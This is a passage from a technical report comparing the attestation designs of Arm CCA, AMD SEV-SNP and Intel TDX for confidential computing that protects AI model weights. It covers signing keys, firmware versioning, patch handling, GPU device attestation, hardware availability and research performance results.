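AMD's report keeps the security version numbers of its firmware in the same eight-byte field, but their order within it depends on the processor. Suppose the value is `48 17 00 00 00 00 00 0a`, with the highest byte first. On the processors code-named Milan and Genoa, the second byte is the version of the SNP firmware, which manages confidential guests, so the version is 23 (hexadecimal 17). On the newer Turin processors, the second byte is reserved and the fifth holds the SNP version, which would be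 zero. The Verifier has to know the processor model to interpret the field, and AMD added the model to the report only in an October 2024 revision of its specification.

A fixed layout also needs a value in every field, so a Verifier has to recognise two cases where zeros stand in for missing data. The signature field is all zeros if the hypervisor configures the Secure Processor not to use the chip's key, and the 64 bytes of caller data are zeros if the host rather than the guest requests the report.

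The labelled format has a different weakness, because skipping an unknown claim can be unsafe. If a future CCA token had a claim reporting that some protection failed to start, an older Verifier could ignore it and approve the platform. The library that could not parse AMD's version 5 would have blocked genuine servers, with no risk of approving a bad one. Arm can make strict Verifiers reject the new tokens by changing the profile string whenever it adds an important claim, but those Verifiers would then need an upgrade to accept them, as Trustee did.

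Parsing is also riskier for CCA, at least for the token itself. AMD's 1,184-byte report has fields at fixed positions, so reading it takes little code, while a CCA Verifier needs a CBOR decoder that can handle nested maps and several encodings of the same number.

AMD and Intel keys come with certificates, which a Verifier parses in addition to the report. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues point out that Verifier plugins link large C and C++ libraries such as OpenSSL, whose certificate parsing has had flaws that let attackers run code. A CCA Verifier that looks up raw keys does not have to parse certificates from an untrusted sender. Cloud providers also add their own wrappers. Trustee treats AMD and Intel evidence as four platforms because each comes in one form on bare metal and another on Microsoft's Azure.

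Labels also don't help when nobody has agreed what a value means. The bytes inside the CCA platform config claim have no common layout. AMD's report has a field of single-bit flags for the platform's configuration, and their positions are the same in every report that follows the specification. One flag shows whether processor cores run more than one thread at a time, and another shows whether the chip hides the encrypted contents of memory from the host. If the company wants one rule about memory protection for all its servers, AMD's rigid format is easier to use.

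### Where the signing key is kept

Of the three designs, only CCA has firmware on the main processor hold the key that signs a guest's measurements. Intel's design is the closest to CCA's because a TDX quote also uses one key to certify another. The quoting enclave signs the guest's measurements with its own key. A second signature, made with a key that Intel has certified for the platform, covers a hash of the enclave's key, much as the CPAK's signature covers a hash of the RAK. But Intel keeps the quoting key away from the TDX module, which produces the measurements, whereas CCA's RMM both produces the measurements and holds the RAK.

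Arm's design makes the evidence easier to change. The HES signs a hash of the RAK and never receives the Realm's claims, so a new version of the RMM can add a claim, such as the memory encryption policy, without changing the HES. A chip maker can also adapt the open-source RMM. AMD can update its SNP firmware too, even while guests run, but the Secure Processor accepts only images with a valid signature, and adding a field to the report requires new code in the component that holds the signing key.

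The drawback is that the RMM keeps a signing key, the RAK, in memory while it handles commands from an untrusted hypervisor. An attacker who copies the RAK can sign tokens for nonexistent Realms from any computer. An attacker who takes over Intel's TDX module can also forge reports about guests, but only while controlling that machine, because the authentication code on the module's reports is valid only there and the key that signs quotes is in the quoting enclave.

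The firmware on AMD's Secure Processor that signs the reports also handles more than thirty SNP commands from the hypervisor, for jobs such as launching guests and moving their memory pages. A flaw in that firmware could therefore be as close to the signing key as a flaw in Arm's RMM. The benefit of the separate processor is that software on the main processor cannot read its memory directly.

Tenants must also trust more of the server's firmware with CCA than with Intel's TDX. Intel's white paper on TDX lists the processor hardware, the TDX module, the quoting enclave and a few code modules that Intel authenticates as the only components a guest must trust. It classes the BIOS and system management mode, which is highly privileged firmware, as untrusted. CCA's trusted base includes the boot loaders and the EL3 monitor, which several companies may have written.

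Intel's design is safer for valuable model weights because it separates measuring from signing. CCA can come close to this with an optional interface that lets the HES or another component sign for the RMM, but the tenant must still trust the boot firmware and the monitor. The best argument for trusting this larger body of code is that outsiders can read much of the reference code and compare its hashes with those in the platform token.

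### One root or many

AMD and Intel each certify the keys in their own chips. AMD's usual signing key is the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK), which each chip derives from its own secrets and the security version numbers of its firmware. For Intel servers, an Intel provisioning service issues certificates for platform keys, and each certificate request includes the platform's security versions. With root certificates from AMD and Intel, a Verifier can check SEV-SNP and TDX servers from any cloud provider.

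Arm licenses its architecture to many chip makers, so no single manufacturer root covers all CCA machines. Each chip maker can program its own secrets and run its own endorsement service. A Verifier that supports several vendors may need a separate source of keys, way to learn about revocations and description of the platform config claim for each vendor.

Intel has a central registration service for servers with several processors. It checks whether a server is genuine and whether its trust has been revoked, then registers all its processors as one platform. CCA vendors have to devise their own arrangements for such servers.

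The argument for having many roots is that they limit the damage if one key is stolen or abused. Anyone with AMD's root key could forge evidence for every kind of AMD server that depends on it, but a root key stolen from one CCA vendor would not certify another vendor's chips. Customers who distrust a chip maker can also exclude its root and still use CCA.

This protection depends on the Verifier's policy. Suppose each of five endorsers has a 1% chance of a serious key compromise in a year, independently of the others. A Verifier that accepts "any genuine CCA platform" is exposed to all five, so its risk is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%, nearly five times that of a Verifier with one root. If the model company's provider uses chips from only one of the five, the company should accept only that vendor's keys, which reduces its risk to 1%.

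AMD also offers a signing key for each cloud provider, which the CCA draft lacks. This key, the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK), is derived from a secret that AMD keeps for that provider. The provider requests key material for a particular chip, and AMD encrypts it so that only that chip can use it. A report signed with this key shows that the provider enrolled the machine, so an attacker with a genuine AMD server in a laboratory could not produce one without the provider's help. On CCA, the model company has to keep its own list of the provider's Instance IDs instead.

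CoRIM, which also has a draft profile for AMD evidence, would ease some of the fragmentation, but each vendor would still have to publish its files and keep them current.

### Firmware hashes and security version numbers

The CCA platform token identifies firmware mainly by its hash. AMD's report identifies it by a security version number (SVN), a counter that normally goes up when the supplier fixes a security flaw. The report also has ordinary release numbers for the SNP firmware, but no hash of its code.

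An SVN lets a Verifier require a minimum version. If version 23 of AMD's SNP firmware fixes a flaw, the Verifier can require 23 or higher, and the same rule will accept versions 24 and 25. Intel calls the combined patch versions of everything in a platform's trusted computing base the "TCB level", and a Verifier can likewise require a minimum level.

CCA has no equivalent number. The version attribute of a software component is optional text, and Frost and colleagues leave its meaning to the supplier. Deshpande and Fossati allow a version in a reference record but forbid the field that specifies how to compare versions. A program that sorted the text alphabetically would put release 1.10 before release 1.9. The Verifier therefore needs a list of acceptable hashes or an ordered record of releases.

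Maintaining that list takes work. Suppose the company uses five Arm server designs that each get a firmware release every month, and it accepts the latest three releases for each. If each platform reports thirteen components, as in the draft's example, the Verifier holds 15 records with 195 measurements in total and receives 60 new records a year. By contrast, for three generations of AMD processors, the Verifier could store three sets of minimum version numbers and change them only after a security fix.

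In return, a tenant learns much more from hashes. The tenant can compile open-source firmware and, if the build is reproducible, check that the server runs exactly that code. Different programs can have the same SVN, so a tenant who relies on it has to trust the supplier to sign only good code and to raise the number when it should. If someone stole the supplier's signing key and signed a doctored build numbered 23, the build would pass the minimum-version rule but would not match a list of accepted hashes.

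SVNs also don't describe some fixes. AMD's platform flags include one for a check that no two addresses lead to the same memory, which is part of the fix for CVE-2024-21944. The Linux kernel documentation (2026) describes a newer interface that lets the host see which flaws the firmware can mitigate and ask it to verify particular mitigations. Each mitigation has a bit whose meaning depends on the processor and the flaw, and AMD publishes these meanings in security bulletins. The version 5 report has fields for these bits, so an AMD Verifier that checks them also needs to maintain a table of their meanings.

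Intel uses both methods. According to its white paper, the loader for the TDX module records the module's hash and SVN in hardware registers. A Verifier can require a minimum SVN for everyday use and check the hash when it needs to identify the exact module. This is the best of the three approaches for the model company, and CCA could adopt it by adding an SVN to each software component.

For the tenant's own software, however, AMD's report can include an SVN and a hash of the signing key, while the CCA realm token has neither. The model company can sign an AMD guest with its own key and give the guest an SVN, so a Verifier can accept "any release from the model company numbered 4 or higher".

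### One flaw, three patches

Suppose researchers find a flaw in the firmware that manages confidential virtual machines, and the flaw lets the host read guest memory. It affects the SNP firmware on AMD, the TDX module on Intel and the RMM on CCA. All three suppliers release fixes, which raise the SVN from 22 to 23 on AMD and Intel and replace build A of the RMM with build B on CCA.

The model company first configures its AMD Verifier to require an SNP version of at least 23. The old firmware, at version 22, cannot pass this check by writing 23 in its report. A chip can derive the VCEK only for its installed firmware version or an earlier one, so the old firmware does not have the key that AMD has certified for version 23.

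The provider can install the AMD fix without restarting the server, but the reported version may not change immediately. Until the provider commits the new image, the hypervisor can still roll back to the old one, and the Secure Processor does not use the new version to derive its signing key. After the commit, the provider can still make reports show version 22 for a while, so that customers have time to fetch new certificates. The company's Verifier would reject the server during both periods, even though the fixed firmware is running. Rejection is justified before the commit, because the provider could still bring the flaw back.

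The company should also check which firmware version was running when the guest launched. If a guest started under version 22, the host may have read or tampered with its memory before the update. AMD's report has a separate field, LAUNCH_TCB, for the firmware versions in place when the guest started or arrived from another machine. If the company also requires version 23 in that field, it will reject the older guests but still accept new ones on the same server.

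Intel's quote makes the same distinction. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, TEE_TCB_SVN gives the version at launch, while TEE_TCB_SVN_2 changes when the provider updates the module while a guest is running. A guest launched before the live update therefore reports 22 in the first field and 23 in the second once the update is done. A Verifier that checked only the second field would accept a guest that had run on the flawed module for weeks.

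On CCA, the company removes build A from its Reference Values and adds build B. If it had approved four monitor builds to run with A, it must withdraw four platform records and obtain four new ones. Until the supplier publishes the new records, the company must either reject servers that have the fix or keep accepting servers that lack it.

If the provider restarts its CCA servers, they report the hash for build B and pass. If it updates them live instead, the Firmware Activity Log will still show build A, which the company no longer accepts, so the servers fail until their next restart.

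That failure also affects Realms created after the update. Neither CCA token shows which firmware was running when a Realm started, so a Verifier cannot tell new Realms from old ones, whereas on AMD and Intel it can. If it accepted every Realm on an updated server, it would also accept those the host might have tampered with. The flaw may also have exposed the RAK while build A was running, which is another reason to insist on a restart. The live update still protects the provider's other customers immediately, but a strict tenant still needs the restart that the update was meant to avoid.

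Fixes can be slow to reach servers on any of these platforms. In *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*, an advisory about a flaw in Secure Processor firmware, AMD tells customers to get the update from their server's manufacturer. But AMD decides which version contains the fix, and the version number is the same for every manufacturer. With CCA, a flaw in the open-source RMM could affect every chip vendor that uses the code, while each vendor builds its own fix and publishes its own hashes. A company whose servers use chips from five vendors might have to wait for five sets of Reference Values before it could reject the flawed firmware everywhere and still keep its service running.

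## Arm servers for AI and the attestation of attached accelerators

After a successful key release, the decrypted weights are in the memory of a Realm, which runs on the CPU. A large model usually runs on a GPU, so the company's software then copies the weights into the GPU's memory. Neither CCA token describes that memory or the firmware that controls it. According to *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing for AI agents, Realm isolation covers only CPU execution and does not natively extend to a separate GPU's memory.

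Suppose the provider installs doctored GPU firmware that sends everything the GPU receives to the host. The server's own firmware is approved and the Realm contains the right software, so the CCA token passes every check and the company releases its key. The weights leak as soon as the Realm copies them to the GPU. The provider might not even need a real GPU, since a hypervisor can emulate a device.

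Isolation blocks devices as well as the host from accessing a Realm's memory, so by default the Realm has to exchange data with the GPU through Normal memory. To keep the data secret, the Realm must encrypt it first and the GPU must decrypt it.

### How a Realm accepts a device

RME device assignment (RME-DA) lets a device, such as an accelerator, access a Realm's memory directly. Each Realm chooses whether a device may access part of its memory. *CAEC* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi et al., 2025) lists RME-DA among the extensions Arm planned for CCA 1.1.

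The design builds on three standards for devices attached through PCI Express, the usual connection between a processor and its add-in cards:

- *SPDM* lets a device prove its identity with a certificate chain and report signed measurements of its firmware.
- *IDE* encrypts the traffic between the processor and the device and detects changes to it.
- *TDISP* locks the device's configuration while a protected virtual machine uses it.

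In outline, a Realm accepts a device as follows:

1. The host tells the RMM about the device and carries SPDM messages between them. The RMM and the device set up a secure session, so the host cannot alter later messages without detection.
2. The RMM arranges encryption keys for the link.
3. The host assigns the device to the Realm, and the device locks its configuration.
4. The RMM gives the Realm hashes of the device's certificate chain, its measurements and a report on its configuration. The Realm fetches the full documents from the host and checks them against the hashes.
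5. The Realm decides whether to trust the device.
6. If it does, it asks the RMM to connect the device's registers and allow it to access the Realm's memory.

The RMM establishes that the documents came from the attached device but does not check whether the device's firmware is acceptable. The Realm must decide that. It can compare the measurements with values in its own image or send the documents to a Verifier, which could be run by the tenant or the device's manufacturer.

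The model company therefore has to review how its approved image decides whether to accept a device. If the image accepts any device the host offers, the RIM will still match and the CCA token will still pass. The platform config claim should report whether the server supports RME-DA and RME-CDA (a related feature for devices that share memory coherently with the processor), but not whether a particular Realm has accepted a device.

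### Where evidence about a device can appear

Device evidence could reach the company's Verifier by three routes.

| Route | What it describes | Who signs it | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU evidence that the guest requests | The GPU's identity and firmware | The GPU | Works without any change to the CCA token |
| A device token within CCA evidence | Not yet defined | Not yet defined | A "TODO" in the draft |
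| Platform extension claim (2404) | Components that joined the platform at runtime | The HES, as part of the platform token | Defined but optional |

#### GPU evidence that the guest requests

*When Agents Handle Secrets* suggests using a Realm as the CPU-side root of attestation alongside a GPU with its own confidential-computing features. AMD's SEV-SNP is already used this way with NVIDIA's H100 GPUs. The Realm's software requests a signed report from the GPU, and the company checks the report and the CCA token separately, each with its own root of trust and Reference Values.

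Valid evidence for both the Realm and a GPU does not prove that the GPU is serving that Realm. The provider could attach a tampered device that forwards the request for a report to a genuine GPU elsewhere. The Realm's driver can prevent this by encrypting its traffic with a session key shared only with the GPU identified in the report. The tampered device could then relay the traffic but could not read the model weights in it.

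The company's key server also needs to know that the report and the Realm belong together. The Realm can extend the calculation it already uses to protect its wrapping key:

realm challenge = SHA-512(Verifier's challenge || public wrapping key || hash of the GPU report)

This shows that software in the Realm had the report when it requested the token, but not that the software connected to the right GPU. The company therefore still has to trust the driver, which it identifies through the RIM and the REMs. If the model runs on eight GPUs, the Realm needs a report from each, and the hash has to cover all eight.

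#### The unfinished device token

The token draft's description of the delegated model ends with "TODO: Device Token". Frost and colleagues do not define the token's contents or give it an entry in the wrapper. A finished version could deliver evidence about a Realm's devices in the same bundle as the other evidence. Until then, a vendor that wants to combine device evidence with the rest has to design its own format, and each Verifier needs code for it.

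#### The platform extension claim

Claim 2404 covers devices that become part of the platform, such as memory added to the server. This memory could hold pages from any Realm, whereas a GPU assigned to one Realm affects only that Realm. Frost and colleagues give a coherent memory device as their example. A memory expander attached through Compute Express Link (CXL), known as a type 3 device in the CXL standard, is one such device.

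Each entry in the claim has up to eight fields.

| Key | Content |
|---|---|
| 1 | Name of the hash algorithm (optional) |
| 2 | Hash of the exchange in which the device reported its measurements |
| 3 | Hash of the device's certificate chain |
| 4 | Whether the link uses IDE |
| 5 | Protocol, such as `spdm-1.2.3` |
| 6 | Hash of the opening SPDM messages, for SPDM versions 1.2.0 to 1.4.0 |
| 7 | Device type, such as `cxl-type-3` |
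| 8 | Where encryption takes place: in the host (0), in the device (1) or nowhere (2) |

In the opening messages, the two sides agree on a protocol version, capabilities and algorithms. A Verifier can use a hash of these messages to detect whether an attacker altered them to make the device use a weaker algorithm.

The claim contains hashes of the certificates and measurements, so the Verifier has to get the originals separately, hash them and compare the results with the hashes in the claim. An untrusted host can deliver the originals, as it can with the Firmware Activity Log.

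Field 8 matters when physical attacks are a concern. Suppose a server protects its own memory at level L3, and the operator adds a CXL device with no encryption. The platform config claim may still show L3, although anyone with a probe could read the Realm pages stored on the new device. A Verifier that requires memory encryption should therefore reject any entry whose field 8 is 2.

A missing claim is harder to interpret because it may mean that the operator has added nothing, that this platform never reports additions, or that the HES signed the platform token before the device was attached. The Verifier needs the vendor's profile document to rule out the second possibility and a recent platform token to rule out the third.

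### Chips, software and services

A customer can use CCA only if the processor implements RME, the host's firmware and hypervisor can create Realms, and a provider offers those Realms to tenants. Processor makers' announcements often establish only the first condition.

| Processor | Silicon | Host software | Service for tenants |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Vera | NVIDIA publishes kernel patches that enable CCA on it | Patches outside the standard Linux kernel | NVIDIA's product pages describe no Realm service |
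| Microsoft Cobalt 200 | Microsoft states that it implements CCA | Not described in the announcements | Ordinary virtual machines in preview, with no mention of Realms |
| Fujitsu MONAKA | In development with CCA support in 2025 | Unclear | Unclear |
| NVIDIA Grace, AWS Graviton4, Google's first Axion | Neoverse V2 cores, which lack RME | Cannot create Realms | Cannot offer Realms |

#### Vera and Rubin

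Vera is the most relevant of these processors for AI because NVIDIA pairs it with its Rubin GPUs. The Vera Rubin NVL72 rack contains 36 Vera processors and 72 GPUs, and NVIDIA says the wider Vera Rubin platform is in full production. NVIDIA advertises "third-generation NVIDIA Confidential Computing" across the whole rack, but its product page for Vera doesn't mention CCA or Realms.

The clearest public evidence of CCA support is in NVIDIA's *Platform Software Patches and Configurations Addendum*, which lists kernel changes for Vera that the standard Linux kernel does not yet include. More than forty of them are labelled "CCA". Their titles cover creating a Realm, loading its first pages, running its virtual processors and separating Realms with memory encryption contexts. An organisation with its own Vera server and suitable firmware could presumably use a kernel with these changes to start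 a Realm and request a token. More work would be needed before tenants of a cloud service could do the same.

NVIDIA dates the public discussion of most of the patches in the list to October 2025, which suggests that they use the hypervisor commands from version 1.0 of the RMM specification. If so, they need a matching RMM, and tenants need a matching RIM calculator. The recommended kernel settings also turn on live firmware activation, so a Verifier for Vera may have to handle measurements that a live update has extended.

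One patch is titled "Prevent Device mappings for Realms", so with this kernel the host apparently cannot give a Realm a GPU through RME device assignment. NVIDIA may protect the path between Vera and Rubin in another way, such as encrypted transfers through Normal memory, but the list of patches doesn't show how. In some of its systems, the two chips are connected by NVIDIA's own NVLink-C2C, so a tenant cannot assume that the PCI Express protections apply. Before trusting the combination with its weights, the model company should ask NVIDIA which evidence covers each GPU, the links between GPUs and the link to the CPU.

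#### Cobalt 200

Bilgin and Stemen (2025) state in *Announcing Cobalt 200* that Microsoft's processor implements CCA and that the first production servers using it were running in Microsoft's data centres by 18 November 2025. Abdollahi and colleagues write in *CAEC* that no commercial hardware implemented the CCA extensions at the time of writing. They may have meant hardware that outsiders could use, since Microsoft did not plan to offer Cobalt 200 to customers until 2026.

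At its Build conference in 2026, Microsoft opened an early-access preview of Cobalt 200 virtual machines (VMs), with eight regions planned. The announcement describes five VM families but doesn't identify any as confidential or mention CCA. It therefore describes no way for customers to launch a Realm or obtain a CCA token, though the processor can apparently support both.

It does say that memory encryption is on by default for every virtual machine, which a customer could easily mistake for Realm protection. Encryption in the memory controller protects against someone who probes the memory chips, but the processor decrypts the data for any software with permission to read it. The hypervisor has that permission for an ordinary virtual machine.

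#### Other Arm servers

Older Arm servers will remain in use for years. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *virtCCA*, named AWS Graviton and Google's Tau T2A machines as examples of deployed servers that could not benefit from CCA, and warned that manufacturers might keep releasing hardware without it. It is unclear whether tenants can use Realms on newer processors at AWS and Google, or on the server processor that Arm sells under its own name.

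Engineers from Fujitsu, Google, Huawei, NVIDIA and Ampere are on the distribution list for Arm's Linux patches, which is a sign of interest but does not show that any of these companies has a product ready.

### Linux and the RMM

Linux has supported CCA guests for much longer than CCA hosts. In February 2025, Price (2025), in *[PATCH v7 00/45] arm64*, reported that the guest code had been accepted for Linux 6.14. A tenant can therefore prepare a Realm image with a standard kernel. Red Hat offers CCA in RHEL 10.1 guests but not on hosts. The guest support is a Technology Preview, Red Hat's term for a feature that customers can try before it is fully supported.

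The host code has taken longer, partly because the RMM specification kept changing. Price posted version 16 of the patch series for KVM, Linux's hypervisor, on 3 August 2026. The first six of its 45 patches let the kernel communicate with the RMM. Most of the rest add support for building and running Realms to KVM, and the last is titled "Enable realms to be created".

Linux's main development branch took in "initial Arm RMM support" on 20 or 21 October, according to Kernel Dispatch's *Linux Kernel Daily* (2026). That description fits the first group of patches better than the whole series, and a kernel with only that group could communicate with the RMM but not run a Realm. The change came too late for Linux 7.3, which was still the latest finished release on 8 November, when Torvalds announced the second test version of 7.4 (*Linux 7.4-rc2*, 2026). A provider that wants to run Realms on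 7.3 has to add the host patches itself, as NVIDIA does for Vera.

Device assignment is further behind. Price's August series, like NVIDIA's list, includes a patch that prevents device mappings for Realms. Version 0.5.0 of the open-source RMM firmware, which Abdollahi and colleagues used, did not support device assignment. The cover letter for July's Linux patches, *[PATCH v15 00/37] arm64*, reports that the RMM had since gained most of the version 2.0 features that the series needs. This is progress for ordinary Realms, but it does not show that device assignment is ready, because the series does not use it.

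### Performance figures from substitute hardware

Researchers have built several systems that extend CCA to accelerators or shared memory, but they had no CCA processors to test them on. The table shows what three projects used instead.

| System | Purpose | Test platform | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAI | Let Realms use accelerators | Arm's simulator, plus estimates from an Armv8 board | Protected access costs far less than encrypted transfers |
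| virtCCA | Provide CCA's interfaces on older chips | Real Arm servers without CCA | Less than 29.7% overhead in one version |
| CAEC | Share private memory between Realms | Arm's simulator for correctness, a Radxa board without CCA for speed | Up to 209 times fewer CPU cycles than encrypted messages |

#### Accelerators in ACAI

*ACAI* (2023) describes its system as the first to give Realms secure access to devices. The system requires no changes to the CCA hardware or the accelerators. It adapts the Linux kernel and existing device drivers, so applications can use a GPU or FPGA (a chip that users can reconfigure) much as they did before.

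The researchers compared two modes. In encrypted mode, software encrypts the data that travels between the Realm and the accelerator. In protected mode, CCA's isolation extends to the accelerator, so the data doesn't need this encryption. The average overhead compared with native execution was 49× in encrypted mode and 0.7× in protected mode. If "overhead" means extra time, a job that normally takes 10 seconds would take 500 seconds in encrypted mode and 17 in protected mode. The researchers call protected mode "close to native", which overstates its performance if it adds 70% to the running time.

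These figures come from a simulator, so they should not guide a purchase. Abdollahi and colleagues warn that Arm's simulator runs code correctly but cannot measure performance. ACAI's estimate from an Armv8 board supports the general finding, with encrypted mode having about 80 times the overhead of protected mode. But that board had no CCA, and a GPU with built-in encryption hardware should narrow the gap. The results are good evidence that software encryption is a poor way to send data to an accelerator, but they give only a weak indication of the overhead of a Realm with a Rubin GPU.

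#### A CCA interface on TrustZone

Xu and colleagues' virtCCA runs confidential virtual machines in TrustZone's Secure world on servers without RME. A small monitor replaces the RMM and offers commands with the same parameters and results as the RMM's, so software written for one needs few changes to run on the other.

The virtCCA timings come from real servers. On processors that support virtualization in the Secure world, the overhead was below 29.7% for tasks with heavy disk and network use. A version for older processors ran faster than ordinary virtual machines in most tests, probably because it avoids the overhead of hardware virtualization. Neither result can be used to predict the speed of a Realm, since TrustZone isolates memory differently. virtCCA reserves one fixed block of memory at startup, while RME can move individual pages between worlds.

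A tenant should also not assume that compatible commands mean equivalent protection. The Verifier needs to identify such a machine as relying on TrustZone, and should not accept its evidence under a policy written for processors with RME.

#### Shared model weights in CAEC

Realms cannot normally share private memory with each other. If the model company runs three Realms that serve the same model on the CPU, the server must hold three copies of the weights. Messages between the Realms have to pass through memory that the host can read, so the Realms must encrypt them.

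CAEC modifies the RMM so that Realms can share a region that stays hidden from the host and from all other Realms. It works in three stages:

1. The modified RMM adds a claim to the realm token that identifies the individual Realm. The owners check each other's tokens and give their own Realms the identifiers of the Realms they accept.
2. One Realm offers a region of its memory, and the other asks to attach to it. Each must name the other, and both must agree on the region's size.
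3. The RMM maps the same physical pages into both Realms. The second Realm cannot pass its access on to a third, and the first can later withdraw it.

The identifier fills a gap in the standard token, because neither the RIM nor the RPV proves that a Realm is unique.

Abdollahi and colleagues measured the memory needed to run several language models, including a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 that takes up 1,921 MB.

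| Number of Realms | Separate copies | One shared copy | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,200 MB | 3,530 MB | 32.3% |
| 3 | 7,800 MB | 4,330 MB | 44.4% |

With sharing, the third Realm adds 800 MB instead of 2,600 MB. In a test with the much smaller GPT-2, the average response took 13.4 seconds whether the model was in private or shared memory. For messages between Realms, CAEC used 25 to 209 times fewer CPU cycles than encryption with OpenSSL, with larger savings for larger messages. It performed about as well as unencrypted messages through Normal memory, so the savings come from avoiding encryption.

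The speed tests ran on *OpenCCA* (2025), a research framework that imitates CCA on boards without it. OpenCCA runs the Realm world inside the Normal world, so it offers no hardware isolation and omits the overhead of checking the granule protection table on each memory access, as Abdollahi and colleagues acknowledge. The memory savings should hold on real CCA hardware because they depend on how many copies the server stores, but the timings are less certain.

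Adding a page to a Realm took 14.2% (1.3 microseconds) longer than with the standard RMM but used only 0.4% more CPU cycles, which is puzzling. Starting a Realm involves about 33,000 of these operations, so the total added delay would be only about 43 milliseconds.

A provider that adopted CAEC would have to replace the standard RMM with one that has 1,825 more lines of code. The platform token would then contain a different measurement for the RMM, and every tenant on that server, including those who never share memory, would have to decide whether to accept it. CAEC also doesn't help with models that run on a separate GPU, because it protects a region of the server's own memory.
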